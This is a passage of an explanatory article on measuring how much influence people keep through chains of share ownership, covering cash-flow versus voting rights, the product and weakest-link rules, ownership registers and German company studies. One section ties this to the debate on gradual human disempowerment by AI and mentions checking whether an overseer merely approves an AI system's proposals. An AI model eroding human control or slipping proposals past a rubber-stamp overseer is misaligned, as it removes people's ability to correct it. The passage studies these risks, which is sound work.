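# Tracing human influence through chains of ownership and nested organizations

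## What is being measured, and why chains make it hard

An ownership chain is a sequence of holders in which each owns or directs the next, from a person at the top down to an organization that makes, sells or runs something. A shopkeeper who owns a shop is at the top of a very short chain. Large companies are usually at the bottom of longer ones, because people hold them through pension plans, investment funds, holding companies and parent companies. Economists, lawyers and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have tried to determine how much influence an owner still has at the bottom of a chain, but they have not agreed on one way to measure it.

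Suppose a nurse pays part of each month's salary into a workplace pension. The pension plan puts the money into an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a published list. One of those companies sells hospital supplies and owns a smaller firm that makes syringes. How much say does the nurse have over the syringe maker? Some of its profits ultimately belong to the nurse, but the nurse has probably never heard of it and could not vote at its shareholders' meeting, where the parent company may be the only shareholder.

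Each step in this chain is a link, and a link often has a number attached, such as a fund's 8% stake in a company. The pension plan, the fund and the parent company are layers. A layer sits between two links, receives influence from above and passes some of it on. The nurse at the top is the ultimate owner, a holder (normally a human being) whom nobody else owns.

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, use that last term more broadly. They traced the holders of large listed companies in 27 rich economies, and they let a chain end at a government or at a company with no large shareholder. They point out that a firm below such a company is hard to classify. One can say that it has no real owner, since the managers above it answer to no owner, or that those managers control it. The syringe maker is in this position if nobody holds a large stake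 in its parent.

American households and nonprofits hold a great deal of money through chains like the nurse's. The Federal Reserve's *Balance Sheet of Households and Nonprofit Organizations* (2026) puts their company shares at $66.5 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. They held $20.5 trillion of that indirectly, about 31%, including $9.9 trillion through mutual funds and $8.0 trillion through private pension plans in which the saver bears the gains and losses. The indirect portion is actually larger, because the table leaves out the shares behind pensions that promise a fixed income. "Directly held" also describes only the top link, since a person who owns shares in a parent company outright is still two links away from its subsidiaries.

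### Three questions about one chain

An ordinary share gives its holder a cash-flow right, which is a claim to a portion of the organization's profits, and a voting right, which is a portion of the votes. A company can separate these rights by issuing shares with extra votes or none, and a chain can separate them even when every share in it is ordinary. In the nurse's chain, this happens at the fund. The Mercatus Center's *Reforming Index Fund Voting* explains that the law treats the index fund as the owner of the shares and gives it the votes. The people who put in the money own only shares in the fund, although some fund managers now ask them how they would like to vote. One link further down, the parent company's directors decide how to vote its shares in the syringe maker.

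Neither right is the same as control, the ability to settle an organization's decisions. A holder with 51% of the votes can usually settle most of them, and a holder with 49% who faces that majority can settle none. Influence is different again: it is the degree to which an organization's decisions would change if a person's wishes changed. So "how much say does the nurse have?" could mean any of these:

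- Who can claim the profits?
- Who can settle a decision?
- Whose changed wishes would change the outcome?

The answers can differ widely for a single person. In the mid-1990s Peter Munk was founder, chairman and chief executive of Barrick Gold, a Canadian mining company. He held 79.7% of the votes but only 7.3% of the capital in a listed holding company, Horsham, which in turn held 16.3% of Barrick. Multiplying the two ownership stakes gives Munk about 1.2% of Barrick's profits. La Porta and colleagues say that he evidently controlled Barrick. Yet under their main test, which requires more than 20% of the votes at every link, Barrick has no controlling owner because Horsham's stake is too small. Under their looser 10% test, Munk qualifies. None of these figures shows how differently Barrick would have acted had Munk wanted something else. Presumably the difference would have been large,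 but he also ran the company, and share registers don't record the influence that comes from running it.

Political scientists have long studied the question about changed wishes. Robert Dahl gave the standard formulation in 1957, which *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) restates. It measures one person's power over another by how far the first can get the second to do things the second would not otherwise have done. If the nurse wants the syringe maker to keep its prices down, and it does so because a competitor is cheaper, the nurse has got the desired result but had no influence on it. An estimate of influence therefore needs a baseline, an account of what the organization would have done anyway.

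An estimate also has to specify whether one person's wishes change or many people's, because the effect can differ within the same chain. If one nurse out of ten million savers changes their mind about syringes, nothing happens, but if all ten million savers do, the fund's managers may well hear about it, and some of them may vote differently.

Dahl's test misses some kinds of power, and the same 2026 paper lists the classic examples. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in 1962 that people can exercise power by keeping options off the table, without having to overrule anyone. A shareholder who wins every vote has less say than the record suggests if managers choose what comes to a vote. Steven Lukes added in 1974 that power can also shape what people want. This is a problem for any measure based on wishes, because if an adviser has shaped what the nurse wants, the syringe maker could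 respond faithfully to the nurse's wishes and still be responding to the adviser.

A person can also have control but little influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, describes someone who is given a remote control for the universe with no explanation of the buttons. Its more practical example is an overseer who approves whatever an AI system proposes. One can test for this by slipping in proposals the overseer should reject and counting how many are approved. The same test would work on a board of directors.

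Researchers who measure corporate power do not always keep these questions separate. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, describe control as "the chances of seeing one's own interest prevailing" in a firm's strategy. That is close to the ability to settle decisions, but a shareholder who always happens to agree with the majority also prevails every time. Their results show how far profits and control can diverge. They mapped the owners and subsidiaries of 43,060 transnational corporations and found that 737 holders, 0.61% of the total, had 80% of the control over the corporations' combined revenue. The top holders had ten times as much control as would be expected from their wealth. Many of them were financial institutions, and Vitali and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over whether such institutions buy shares to steer companies. They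 conclude only that the top holders are in a position to exert considerable control, and do not settle how much would change if those holders wanted something different.

Fifteen years later there is still no agreed measure. In *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) sort the existing methods into six families, including methods that count winning coalitions of voters and methods that trace control down the links. They find no framework that connects the families, and note that even within the voting family, different indices can give the same holder different scores. Part of the problem is that some methods identify whoever is at the end of the chain, while others measure the power of the layers in between. The difference is large for the nurse, because a method of the second kind could find a great deal of power in the chain and attribute all of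 it to the fund manager.

### Why ownership matters in the argument about AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a conference paper, that AI could cause an effectively irreversible loss of human influence without any sudden seizure of power. They call this gradual disempowerment, and it is slower than the takeover that most accounts of humans losing control to AI involve. People steer the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit means such as voting and consumer choice, and partly implicitly, because these systems have needed human workers and participation to function. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, both kinds of steering can weaken. A loss in one domain can speed up losses in the others, since money shapes politics and culture, and they shape the economy in return.

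Calling an economy human-run because every share traces back to a human being assumes that influence survives the chain of ownership. This assumption matters because owning companies looks like the obvious safeguard if people can no longer bargain with their labour.

The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that owning capital is a safeguard against humans losing power. By default, humans, or a small fraction of them, will keep owning capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to humans. If they do earn wages, competition from ever more copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the machines. If that fails, governments can tax AI income at more than 50% and distribute the proceeds. Davidson expects economic power to become concentrated in a few hands, which he considers a serious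 danger, but he does not expect everyone to lose power. He guesses that all humans losing power while AI systems do what their developers intend is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims.

Jan Kulveit, the lead author of the disempowerment paper, took the economic part of this reply to be roughly that everyone owns index funds and the state taxes AIs. One of his objections was that it is hard to index an economy during a technological upheaval, citing Beren (2024), *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. An index fund buys companies that are already in the index, but much of the growth in the Industrial Revolution went to new firms, and no fund today can buy into every start-up. Beren calculates that if existing owners capture 99% of the new value in each round of growth and newcomers keep the rest, the original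 owners' share shrinks by 1% a round and halves in about 69 rounds. Beren thinks the real capture rate is probably below 50%, and at 50% the share drops below 1% in seven rounds. But the calculation assumes that nothing flows back to the original owners, and Davidson's taxes would be such a flow.

Kulveit then argued that property and taxation both need a state to enforce them, so more would depend on the state. Davidson asked why it would be more than now, since property already depends entirely on the state. A reasonable answer is that a worker who loses their savings can keep earning, but someone who lives on capital alone has no other income.

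The point most relevant to chains is that an institution can collect income in someone's name while that person has almost no say in how it does so or where the money goes. Kulveit's example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from offices that collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century. Medieval kings had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money, unlike the present king. The example shows that a title can remain after the power that came with it is gone. But it is weaker evidence of a quiet, gradual loss of power than it looks, since English kings lost much of theirs through civil war and revolution.

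Beren makes the corresponding claim about savers. He argues that pensions connect savers to fast-growing companies through a long chain of middlemen who each take a cut, and give savers no control over those companies. Even large investors can mostly only stop managers' worst excesses, because managers know and care far more about the company than someone with small stakes in hundreds of firms. Beren expects the gap to widen when AI systems run the companies. He offers no measurement to support the claim that savers have no control.

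Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides answer different questions. Davidson's argument about capital income concerns who can claim the profits, and on that question it is fairly strong. Kulveit's tax collector and Beren's managers concern whose wishes change what an organization does. On that question, Davidson replies that owners with truthful AI advisers would find out what was being done with their property and could stop it. Whether they could stop it depends on what each layer between them and the company does with an instruction.

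The same distinction applies to proposals for sharing the gains from AI. Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI*, on the economy after AI can do most human work, describes universal basic capital. Under this scheme, a government gives people assets, such as equity in an index fund or in AI firms, so that they can live off the dividends. The scheme could fully succeed as a source of income and still give recipients no more say over an AI firm than the nurse has over the syringe maker.

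### A test chain

A much simpler chain shows how much the results of the usual methods differ. A person holds 60% of company A, A holds 40% of company B, and B holds 30% of company C. Thousands of small shareholders own the rest of each company. Every share carries one vote and the same claim on profits. No company owns shares in one above it, and the person has no other direct or indirect stake in C.

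| Link | Stake | Who holds the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Person to A | 60% | small, scattered holders |
| A to B | 40% | small, scattered holders |
| B to C | 30% | small, scattered holders |

Common rules credit the person with anywhere from 7.2% to 100% of C. The low figure comes from multiplying the ownership shares along the chain, and the high one from working out who would win the vote at each company in turn. A rule that counts only outright majorities would credit the person with nothing, because A owns less than half of B.

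The 7.2% figure is a sound measure of who can claim C's profits, provided that every company pays its profits out. *De Facto Control* (2017) objects to using it to measure who can settle C's decisions. Once A has prevailed at B's shareholder meeting, the votes of B's other shareholders no longer affect what B does at C's meeting, but multiplying the stakes still counts them. The 100% figure avoids that mistake, but it assumes that the small shareholders either split their votes or don't vote, and that the directors of A and B do what the shareholder above them wants.

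## Mapping the chain: who owns, who votes and who decides

The test chain had a number on every link. Anyone studying a real chain has to find the links first, and profits, votes and decisions often go to different people at the same layer. Drawing the chain three times, once for each, is a reliable way to keep them apart.

1. Draw the money map from the bottom up. List everyone with a claim on the final organization's profits, write each share on its link, and do the same for every holder that is itself an organization.
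2. Draw the votes map over the same organizations. At each one, write down who casts votes at its meetings and what percentage they cast.
3. Draw the decisions map by naming the people who settle what each organization does, including how it votes any shares it holds. Beside each name, note who can dismiss that person.

The next step is to mark every layer where the maps differ. In the nurse's chain, the money map runs unbroken from the syringe maker up to the nurse. The votes map departs from it at the index fund, because the fund's manager votes the shares in the hospital supplier. The decisions map shows mostly employees: the syringe maker's managing director, the supplier's executives and a few people on the fund manager's voting team. The supplier's board could dismiss the managing director this week, but the nurse can at most move the pension money elsewhere, if the plan allows it.

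### What each layer does to the maps

The table treats each common layer as a holder of shares in something further down the chain.

| Layer | Legal owner of the shares | Who casts the votes | Who can replace the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | The subsidiary | Its directors | The parent company |
| Holding company | The holding company | Its directors | Its shareholders, by majority |
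| Listed company with two share classes | The company | Its directors | Whoever has most of the votes, often the founders |
| Index fund | The fund | The fund's manager | Formally, the fund's board |
| Pension fund with trustees | The trustees | The trustees, or a manager they hire | Trustees can replace the manager; the employer, the members or both choose the trustees |
| Custodian or nominee | The nominee, on paper | The client behind the account, by instruction | The client, by moving the account |

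Wholly owned subsidiaries are simple to trace individually, since all three maps lead straight to the parent, but tracing them becomes difficult when a group has many. Rungi, Morrison and Pammolli (2018), in *Global Ownership and Hierarchies of Firms*, traced 53.5 million companies as of 2015 and counted 389 subsidiaries under Microsoft, in 79 countries. The Toyota group had 2,239. It also had eight parent companies at the top, each with a stake of roughly 20–25% in the other seven, and circular holdings like these require a separate method of calculation.

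A holding company can delay payments to its owners, because its directors may reinvest the dividends it receives from companies below it. It can also give a person control through several stakes that each look too small to do so. Rungi and colleagues distinguish four routes to control. A shareholder can own a majority outright, or own a majority of a company that owns a majority of the next. A shareholder can also combine minority stakes, some held directly and some through companies it already controls. A single minority stake can also be enough if the other holders are too fragmented to unite against it. Accurate ownership percentages are enough to identify the majorities and the combined stakes, but identifying a dominant minority also requires knowing who holds the rest.

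When a company has two share classes with different voting rights, the map of money differs from the map of votes at the link between the company and its shareholders. Suppose the founders hold 10 of the company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the public holds the other 90, with one vote each. The founders can claim 10% of the profits, but they cast 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, which is enough to choose the board.

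An index fund's board can in principle dismiss the manager but very rarely does. The manager usually set up the fund and gave it its name. Pension trustees have more choice. If they buy units in an index fund, the votes go to the fund. If they hold company shares in their own account, they can vote themselves or tell their manager how to vote. A pension plan can therefore appear on the votes map for only part of its money.

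Custodians are banks that keep securities safe for clients, and a nominee is a person or company listed on the share register on a client's behalf. Most US-listed shares are registered to one nominee, Cede & Co., which belongs to the country's central share depository. It has no claim to the profits and doesn't decide how the shares are voted. Nominees in private companies deserve more suspicion, since a lawyer or relative may be holding the shares to keep the real owner's name off the register.

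### Where tracing stops

An ownership chain eventually reaches a holder that nobody owns. *Global ownership and corporate control networks* (Rungi, Morrison and Pammolli, 2017) gives households and public authorities as examples of such ultimate owners. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (Glattfelder and Battiston, 2009) uses a longer list that includes foundations, cooperative societies and registered associations. Its map of 48 stock markets has 106,141 such holders and 24,877 listed companies.

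The longer list includes different kinds of organization. A cooperative has members who vote and may share its surplus, so one could keep tracing to them. A foundation normally has no shareholders. Its board spends the money on a purpose written down by a founder who may be long dead. The Danish foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, for example, has no owner for more data to reveal.

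Under European law, the chain must still end in a human being. The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, defines a beneficial owner as a natural person who ultimately owns or controls an organization. Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) reproduces the articles on difficult cases, such as foundations. A foundation's beneficial owners are its founders, the members of its management and supervisory bodies, its beneficiaries and anyone else who controls it. This list is useful to an investigator, but it combines people who belong on different maps, since the beneficiaries belong on the money map and the board members on the decisions map.

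Under the law, an investment fund's beneficial owners are the people who hold at least 25% of the units, can influence the investment policy or control the fund in some other way. An index fund with a million savers probably has nobody with 25%, so anyone identified is likely to be someone who runs it. If a bank can find no beneficial owner behind a customer, it must record that and identify the customer's senior managers, so the people named in its file may not be owners.

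Where the tracing stops can change the result more than any error in the percentages. For example, people might hold 40% of a company's profit claims, directly or through funds, while a state holds 25%, a foundation 20%, and a listed company with no large shareholder 15%.

| What counts as human | Human total |
|---|---|
| Only the people the map reaches | 40% |
| Also the state's stake, on behalf of its citizens | 65% |
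| Also the foundation's stake, on behalf of its beneficiaries | 85% |
| Also the listed company's stake, assuming people own all of it | 100% |

The shareholdings are the same in every row, but each step adds an assumption, and some assumptions are much weaker than others. Citizens can vote out the government that manages their 25% in a democracy but not in a dictatorship, though the money map looks the same for both. Beneficiaries may have no say over their foundation. It is better to report the four amounts separately than as a single human total, and to add a line for whatever nobody could trace.

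### Databases and filings

Most large studies start from Orbis, a commercial database of companies and their shareholders. The stakes it records often add up to less than 100% of a company. Glattfelder and Battiston, who used Orbis data from early 2007, scaled the reported stakes up to 100%, arguing that the missing ones are nearly always tiny. This does little harm when 3% is missing. But if a company has only two reported holders, with 30% and 10%, rescaling raises their stakes to 75% and 25%, and the first wrongly appears to be a majority owner.

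They knew that gaps in the data could mislead. Many shareholders seemed to control exactly one company, possibly only because the database listed no other holder for it. When they counted only stakes above 50%, the pattern still held in many countries. This is reassuring only if they applied the cutoff to the original percentages, because rescaling turns a lone reported stake of 10% into 100%.

Form 13F is a better source for votes in US-listed companies. Investment managers file this list of holdings every quarter if they manage at least $100 million of the securities it covers, a threshold Congress set in 1975. For the votes map, the useful part is that managers state whether they have sole, shared or no authority to vote each holding. The form is of little use for the money map because it doesn't identify the clients whose money is invested. It also omits stakes in private companies, and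 managers have 45 days after the quarter ends to file, so they may have sold their holdings by then.

Small holders are mostly invisible in all these sources. An investor in a US-listed company has to disclose a stake only if it exceeds 5% of a class of voting shares, unless another rule applies. The EU regulation generally sets the threshold for an ownership interest at 25%, so five unrelated people with 20% each would all fall below it. The European Commission can lower the threshold for risky types of company, normally to 15% or less, and has until July 2029 to assess whether it should. Bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the certificate, are a smaller gap that the same regulation is closing. Unlisted companies must convert them into registered shares or place them with a financial institution by July 2029, or the votes and dividends attached to them stop.

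### Who may look at the registers

A beneficial-ownership register can name the person behind a private company, which a commercial database can't. In 2018, campaigners used Slovakia's public register to discover that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a major agriculture company, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). Access has since become harder on both sides of the Atlantic.

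In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act requires companies to tell the Treasury who owns and controls them. The register has only ever been open to authorities and some banks. In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted US companies and US persons under an interim rule. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete what US persons had already reported. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report, but only their foreign owners.

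The Act is still law. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two petitions about it, the legal news service MLex reported in *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. Later that month 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn both the interim and the final rule. One of the plaintiffs, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), says in *Attorney General Ellison sues to block Trump Administration’s gift to fraudsters* that 99.9% of businesses are now exempt. The law firm Sidley notes in *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* that the states also want the court to halt the deletion, and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun. The exemption remains in force for now. If the states win after the deletion, the register would have to start again for US owners.

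A 2018 EU directive opened company ownership registers to everyone, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down that access in November 2022 as a breach of privacy. Transparency International EU counts at least eight countries that suspended public access immediately. Fourteen formally kept it, but users often had to identify themselves, pay fees or download records one at a time. These obstacles are a nuisance when checking one company, but they make it nearly impossible to trace a chain through hundreds.

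A 2024 directive gives access to beneficial ownership registers to people who can show a legitimate interest. The European Union's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024) tie that interest to fighting money laundering and related crimes. An academic who studies money laundering should therefore get access, but one who wants to know how much say pension savers have over a syringe maker may well be refused.

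Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put the detailed access rules into national law. On 25 September the Commission sent formal letters to 18 that had not reported doing so in full, giving them two months. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, found that only Austria had brought a new law and working access into force in those two months. Greece had passed a law without opening access, and Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament. Abbott Pugh found no new step by eleven countries. A letter does not mean that a register is shut, because some of the 18, including France and Luxembourg, already let in people with a legitimate interest.

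Even a perfect register of beneficial owners would leave out most shareholders. Latvia tried to go further by publishing online the details of every shareholder in its public limited companies, including each one's number of votes. Seventeen minority shareholders objected. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (September 2026) held that EU law does not require this disclosure, and that publishing the personal data without any condition on access breaches data protection law. Anyone mapping a European company from public sources will therefore have to estimate its small individual shareholders as a group for the foreseeable future.

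### Common mapping errors

The easiest mistake is to assume that the first name on the list is the owner. On US share registers, this would lead to the conclusion that Cede & Co. owns most of corporate America. The mistake is more tempting with fund managers, because they do cast the votes. If a manager's funds hold 8% of a company, the map of votes should show that 8% under the manager, and the map of money should show it under the savers.

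Another mistake is to stop at an unlisted company because the data stop there. Suppose that one family owns two private companies, which hold 35% and 20% of a manufacturer. The family is the manufacturer's majority owner, but a map that stops at the two companies shows only minority shareholders. Middle layers like these are common. Rungi and colleagues found that, of the foreign-owned companies in their data, about 54% were subsidiaries of subsidiaries and 24.5% looked domestic to anyone who checked only the immediate shareholder.

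The most damaging mistake is probably to assume that shares with no recorded holder are spread among many small shareholders. In the test chain, company B controls C with 30% because thousands of small shareholders own the rest. A database entry for C might show only B's 30%, and it would look the same if a single undisclosed investor held 45%. That investor would outvote B whenever the two disagreed and the small shareholders didn't vote, and the person at the top of the chain would have no control over C. Before treating the remaining shares as scattered, one should look for evidence that they are, such as attendance and voting totals from past shareholder meetings. If there is none, the entry on the votes map should be "unknown".

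## Multiplying the links or taking the weakest one

Once every link has a number, there are two easy ways to get one figure for the whole chain: multiply the numbers, or take the smallest. If the stakes from top to bottom are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the formulas are:

- Product rule: s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ
- Weakest-link rule: min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

On the test chain, the product rule gives the person 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 7.2% of company C, and the weakest-link rule gives 30%. The gap tends to widen as chains get longer, because every extra link below 100% lowers the product but lowers the minimum only if it is smaller than all the existing links.

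### Why profits multiply and votes don't

Suppose company C pays out one dollar. B owns 30% of C, so it receives 30 cents. If B and A each pass on what they receive, A gets 40% of B's share, or 12 cents, and the person gets 60% of A's share, or 7.2 cents. Almeida, Park and colleagues (2010), in *The structure and formation of business groups*, use the same reasoning to calculate what South Korean families can claim from the companies in their business groups. They note that it holds even if no company pays a dividend. When C keeps the dollar, the person still has a claim on 7.2 cents of it, although whoever controls C decides whether and when the money arrives.

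If several chains lead from one person to C, that person's share of C's profits is the sum of the chains' products. Where a company has two share classes, the multiplication uses shares of profits rather than votes. The method fails if a chain contains a loop, because some of the profit then returns to a company it has already passed through.

Votes work differently because, as in the test chain, whoever wins the vote at one company decides how that company votes at the next. In *Control rights, pyramids, and the measurement of ownership concentration*, Edwards and Weichenrieder (2009) describe an owner with 60% of company A, which has 55% of company B. The owner can claim 33% of B's profits but wins every majority vote at both companies.

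Bare majorities widen the gap. Someone who owns just over half of a company that owns just over half of another controls the second company but has a claim on little more than 25% of its profits. With three such links the claim is about 12.5%, and with ten it is about 0.1%. The person at the top still wins every vote, as long as the directors at each layer do what their majority owner wants.

Economists call this kind of chain a pyramid, and they worry about it because it gives the owner a motive to take money out of the lower company. Suppose the owner with the 33% claim on B also owns all of a supplier, and B overpays that supplier by $1 million. The owner gains $1 million through the supplier and loses only $330,000 through B. The other shareholders of A and B bear the remaining $670,000.

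### Thresholds of 10% and 20%

The weakest-link rule is meant to measure votes instead of profits. Edwards and Weichenrieder trace it to the study of 27 rich economies by La Porta and colleagues, but Almeida and colleagues point out that the study used a slightly different rule. La Porta and colleagues credited the owner at the top with the votes in the last link if every link passed their threshold.

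The methods give different figures for the influence of Li Ka-shing's family over Hutchison Whampoa, then one of Hong Kong's most valuable companies. The family owned 35% of Cheung Kong Holdings, which held 43.9% of Hutchison. Multiplying the links gives 15.4%, taking the weakest link gives 35%, and La Porta and colleagues' definition gives 43.9%.

*Expropriation of Minority Shareholders in East Asia* (Claessens, Djankov and colleagues, 2000) uses the smallest stake in the chain to measure control. In one example, a family owns 11% of a company, which owns 21% of another. By this measure, the family controls 11% of the lower company, though it owns only about 2% of its profits. The family therefore counts as the controlling owner if the cut-off is 10%, but not if it is 20%.

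La Porta and colleagues preferred the 20% cut-off, arguing that 20% of the votes is usually enough to control a large listed company in practice. In support, they found that at least 69% of the family-controlled companies had a family member as chief executive or in a chairman's post. This is decent evidence that the families they identified were in charge, but it does not rule out that families with 15% of the votes were also in control of their companies.

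The choice of threshold matters a good deal. Among the 20 largest listed companies in each country, an average of 36% had no controlling owner at the 20% threshold and 24% had none at the 10% threshold. In Japan, the proportion fell from 90% to 50%, largely because groups of allied companies often held a combined 10% to 20% of a company. Four members of the Mitsui group, for example, together held 12.1% of Toyota.

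Both teams found that pyramids were common. La Porta and colleagues counted a chain as a pyramid only if at least one listed company stood between the owner and the company at the bottom. By that definition, 26% of the companies with a controlling owner were in pyramids. The figure was 31% in countries that gave small shareholders weak legal protection and 18% in those that protected them well. Shares with extra votes mattered less than pyramids, because a holder still needed on average 18.6% of a company's capital to get 20% of its votes.

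*The separation of ownership and control in East Asian Corporations* (Claessens, Djankov and Lang, 2000) examined 2,980 companies in nine economies. More than two-thirds had a single controlling shareholder. In every economy, pyramids and cross-holdings often gave controlling owners a larger share of the votes than of the profits. The gap was widest in small companies and family-controlled ones.

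Part of that gap comes from how they measured it. The smallest link in a chain is larger than the product of all the links unless the others are all 100%. Measuring control by the smallest link and profits by multiplying the links therefore produces a gap in nearly every pyramid, whoever makes the decisions.

### What the weakest link leaves out

Edwards and Weichenrieder (2004), in *How Weak Is the Weakest-Link Principle?*, object that the rule has no theoretical basis, because nothing about how companies vote makes the smallest stake in a chain equal the control at the bottom. The table uses their examples, including a comparison of a single link with four from the 2009 paper.

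| Stakes, from top to bottom | Product rule | Weakest-link rule |
|---|---|---|
| 26%, 25% | 6.5% | 25% |
| 90%, 25% | 22.5% | 25% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.4% | 25% |

The weakest-link rule gives the same score to an owner with 90% of the middle company, who cannot lose a majority vote there, and an owner with 26%, who loses whenever enough of the other owners unite. It also treats a direct stake of 25% like a chain of four such stakes, in which the owner could be outvoted at three more meetings. The product rule distinguishes these cases, but it lowers the 90% owner's score because of the other 10% of votes, which can never change the outcome.

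Thresholds cause a further problem. At the 20% cut-off, a company counts as having no controlling owner even if one shareholder has 19% of the votes and thousands of small shareholders have the rest.

The rule is also of little help when a company has several large owners. In an example from the 2009 paper, companies K and L each own half of company J. One person owns 25% of K and another owns 75%. L also has two owners, with 60% and 40%. Applying the rule to each person gives 25%, 50%, 50% and 40% of J, a total of 165%.

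Edwards and Weichenrieder think it reasonable to require that the scores total 100%, but some of the individual scores seem a bigger problem than the total. Giving the majority owners of K and L 50% each is defensible, because each can block any decision at J. But the person with 40% of L still scores 40% of J, despite losing every vote at L.

Researchers have found ways around this, none of them very satisfactory. La Porta and colleagues counted only the largest owner, after finding no second large shareholder in 75% of the companies that had a controlling one. But Edwards and Weichenrieder cite a study by Mara Faccio and co-authors in which 45.3% of European companies with a controlling owner, and 32.2% of Asian ones, had another owner with at least 10% of the votes.

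Claessens and his co-authors divided control equally among all owners above the threshold. If a family has 30% of the votes and a widely held corporation has 10%, each gets half the control at the 10% cut-off, but the family gets all of it at the 20% cut-off.

### The case of Linotype-Hell

All these difficulties arise in the ownership of Linotype-Hell, a German maker of typesetting equipment, in 1991. Siemens AG, the engineering company, held 33.33% of the votes, a company called Frega held 16.67%, and small shareholders held the rest. The Siemens family held 10% of the votes in Siemens AG, whose other shares were also spread among many small shareholders. Commerzbank owned 40% of Frega, and three other owners had 20% each.

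| Owner | Links | Product rule | Weakest-link rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens family | 10%, 33.33% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Commerzbank | 40%, 16.67% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Each of Frega's three other owners | 20%, 16.67% | 3.3% | 16.7% |

The answer depends on which stakes one traces. Siemens AG was the largest direct shareholder, so tracing only the largest stake leads to the Siemens family, with 10%. If one traces every stake, Commerzbank and Frega's three smaller owners all score higher than the family, even though each of the three had only half as many votes in Frega as Commerzbank. Together, Frega's four owners score 66.7%, although Frega could cast only 16.67% of the votes.

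In the 2009 paper, Edwards and Weichenrieder say that the rule identifies the Siemens family as an ultimate owner at both the 10% and 20% thresholds. The 20% result looks like a mistake, because the family's link is only 10%. Under La Porta and colleagues' definition, the tracing would stop at Siemens AG, and Linotype-Hell would count as controlled by a widely held corporation. The 10% result holds only if a link of exactly 10% is enough, as it was for Claessens and colleagues, whereas La Porta and colleagues required more than 10%.

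### A test on German companies

In their 2004 paper, Edwards and Weichenrieder also tested the rules on 97 large listed German companies, using their ownership at the end of 1991. They measured the largest owner's control in six ways, three based only on direct shareholders and three based on tracing chains to ultimate owners. Some measures used stakes, while others used the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices, which score a holder by how often its votes decide the outcome.

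They then asked how well each measure explained the market-to-book ratio, which is the stock-market value of a company's equity divided by its value in the accounts. Small shareholders should pay less for shares if they expect the largest owner to take money out of the company. More control makes this easier, so it should lower the ratio. A larger claim on the profits should raise it, because the owner would then be taking more of their own money.

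| Measure of control | Average for largest owner | Companies where that owner has 100% | Variation in market-to-book ratio explained (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct votes | 47.2% | 7 | 43% |
| Direct, Shapley-Shubik | 65.5% | 46 | 41% |
| Direct, Banzhaf | 81.5% | 75 | 36% |
| Traced, weakest link | 47.8% | 7 | 42% |
| Traced, Shapley-Shubik | 64.1% | 47 | 44% |
| Traced, Banzhaf | 80.7% | 72 | 39% |

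The same set of companies can thus have 7 or 75 owners with complete control, depending on the measure. The measures differ much less in how well they explain market-to-book ratios. The traced Shapley-Shubik measure did best, but only by a point or two. The published figures imply that each regression used about 30 explanatory variables on 97 companies, so a lead that small is weak evidence that this measure is better.

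Edwards and Weichenrieder also tested the six models in pairs, checking whether one model's predictions would improve the other's. Every model failed clearly against at least one rival. The weakest-link model failed against the traced Shapley-Shubik model and against plain direct votes. Direct votes failed against all three traced measures, so tracing added some information.

The choice of rule could reverse a conclusion. Where the largest owner was a widely held German company, more control was associated with a higher market-to-book ratio under the weakest-link rule, but with a lower one under direct votes or either Shapley-Shubik measure.

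Tracing chains barely changed the averages, mainly because there was often little to trace. In 70 of the 97 companies, the largest direct shareholder was not itself a company with large owners. Direct stakes were also big, with a median of 49% for the largest holder. The weakest-link average rose slightly after tracing, presumably because some owners held stakes through more than one chain. A single chain cannot raise the average, because its smallest link is never larger than its last. Tracing also did little to separate control from profits. The correlation between the largest owner's control and profit claim was 0.91 for direct votes and 0.88 under the weakest-link rule.

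The 2009 paper used a larger sample, 207 German companies from 1991 to 1993. Under the weakest-link rule, neither the largest owner's control nor their claim on profits had any detectable effect on company value. Edwards and Weichenrieder then separated companies in pyramids from the others. More control lowered value and a larger profit claim raised it in companies outside pyramids, as expected. They found no clear effect in pyramids, where the rule has to combine links. They conclude that the rule is a poor measure of control through pyramids.

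That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimates rely on changes within each company over three years in which ownership hardly changed. The sample also has too few pyramids, because Edwards and Weichenrieder left out companies whose chains ended at an unlisted firm with no ownership data.

### How far the German result carries

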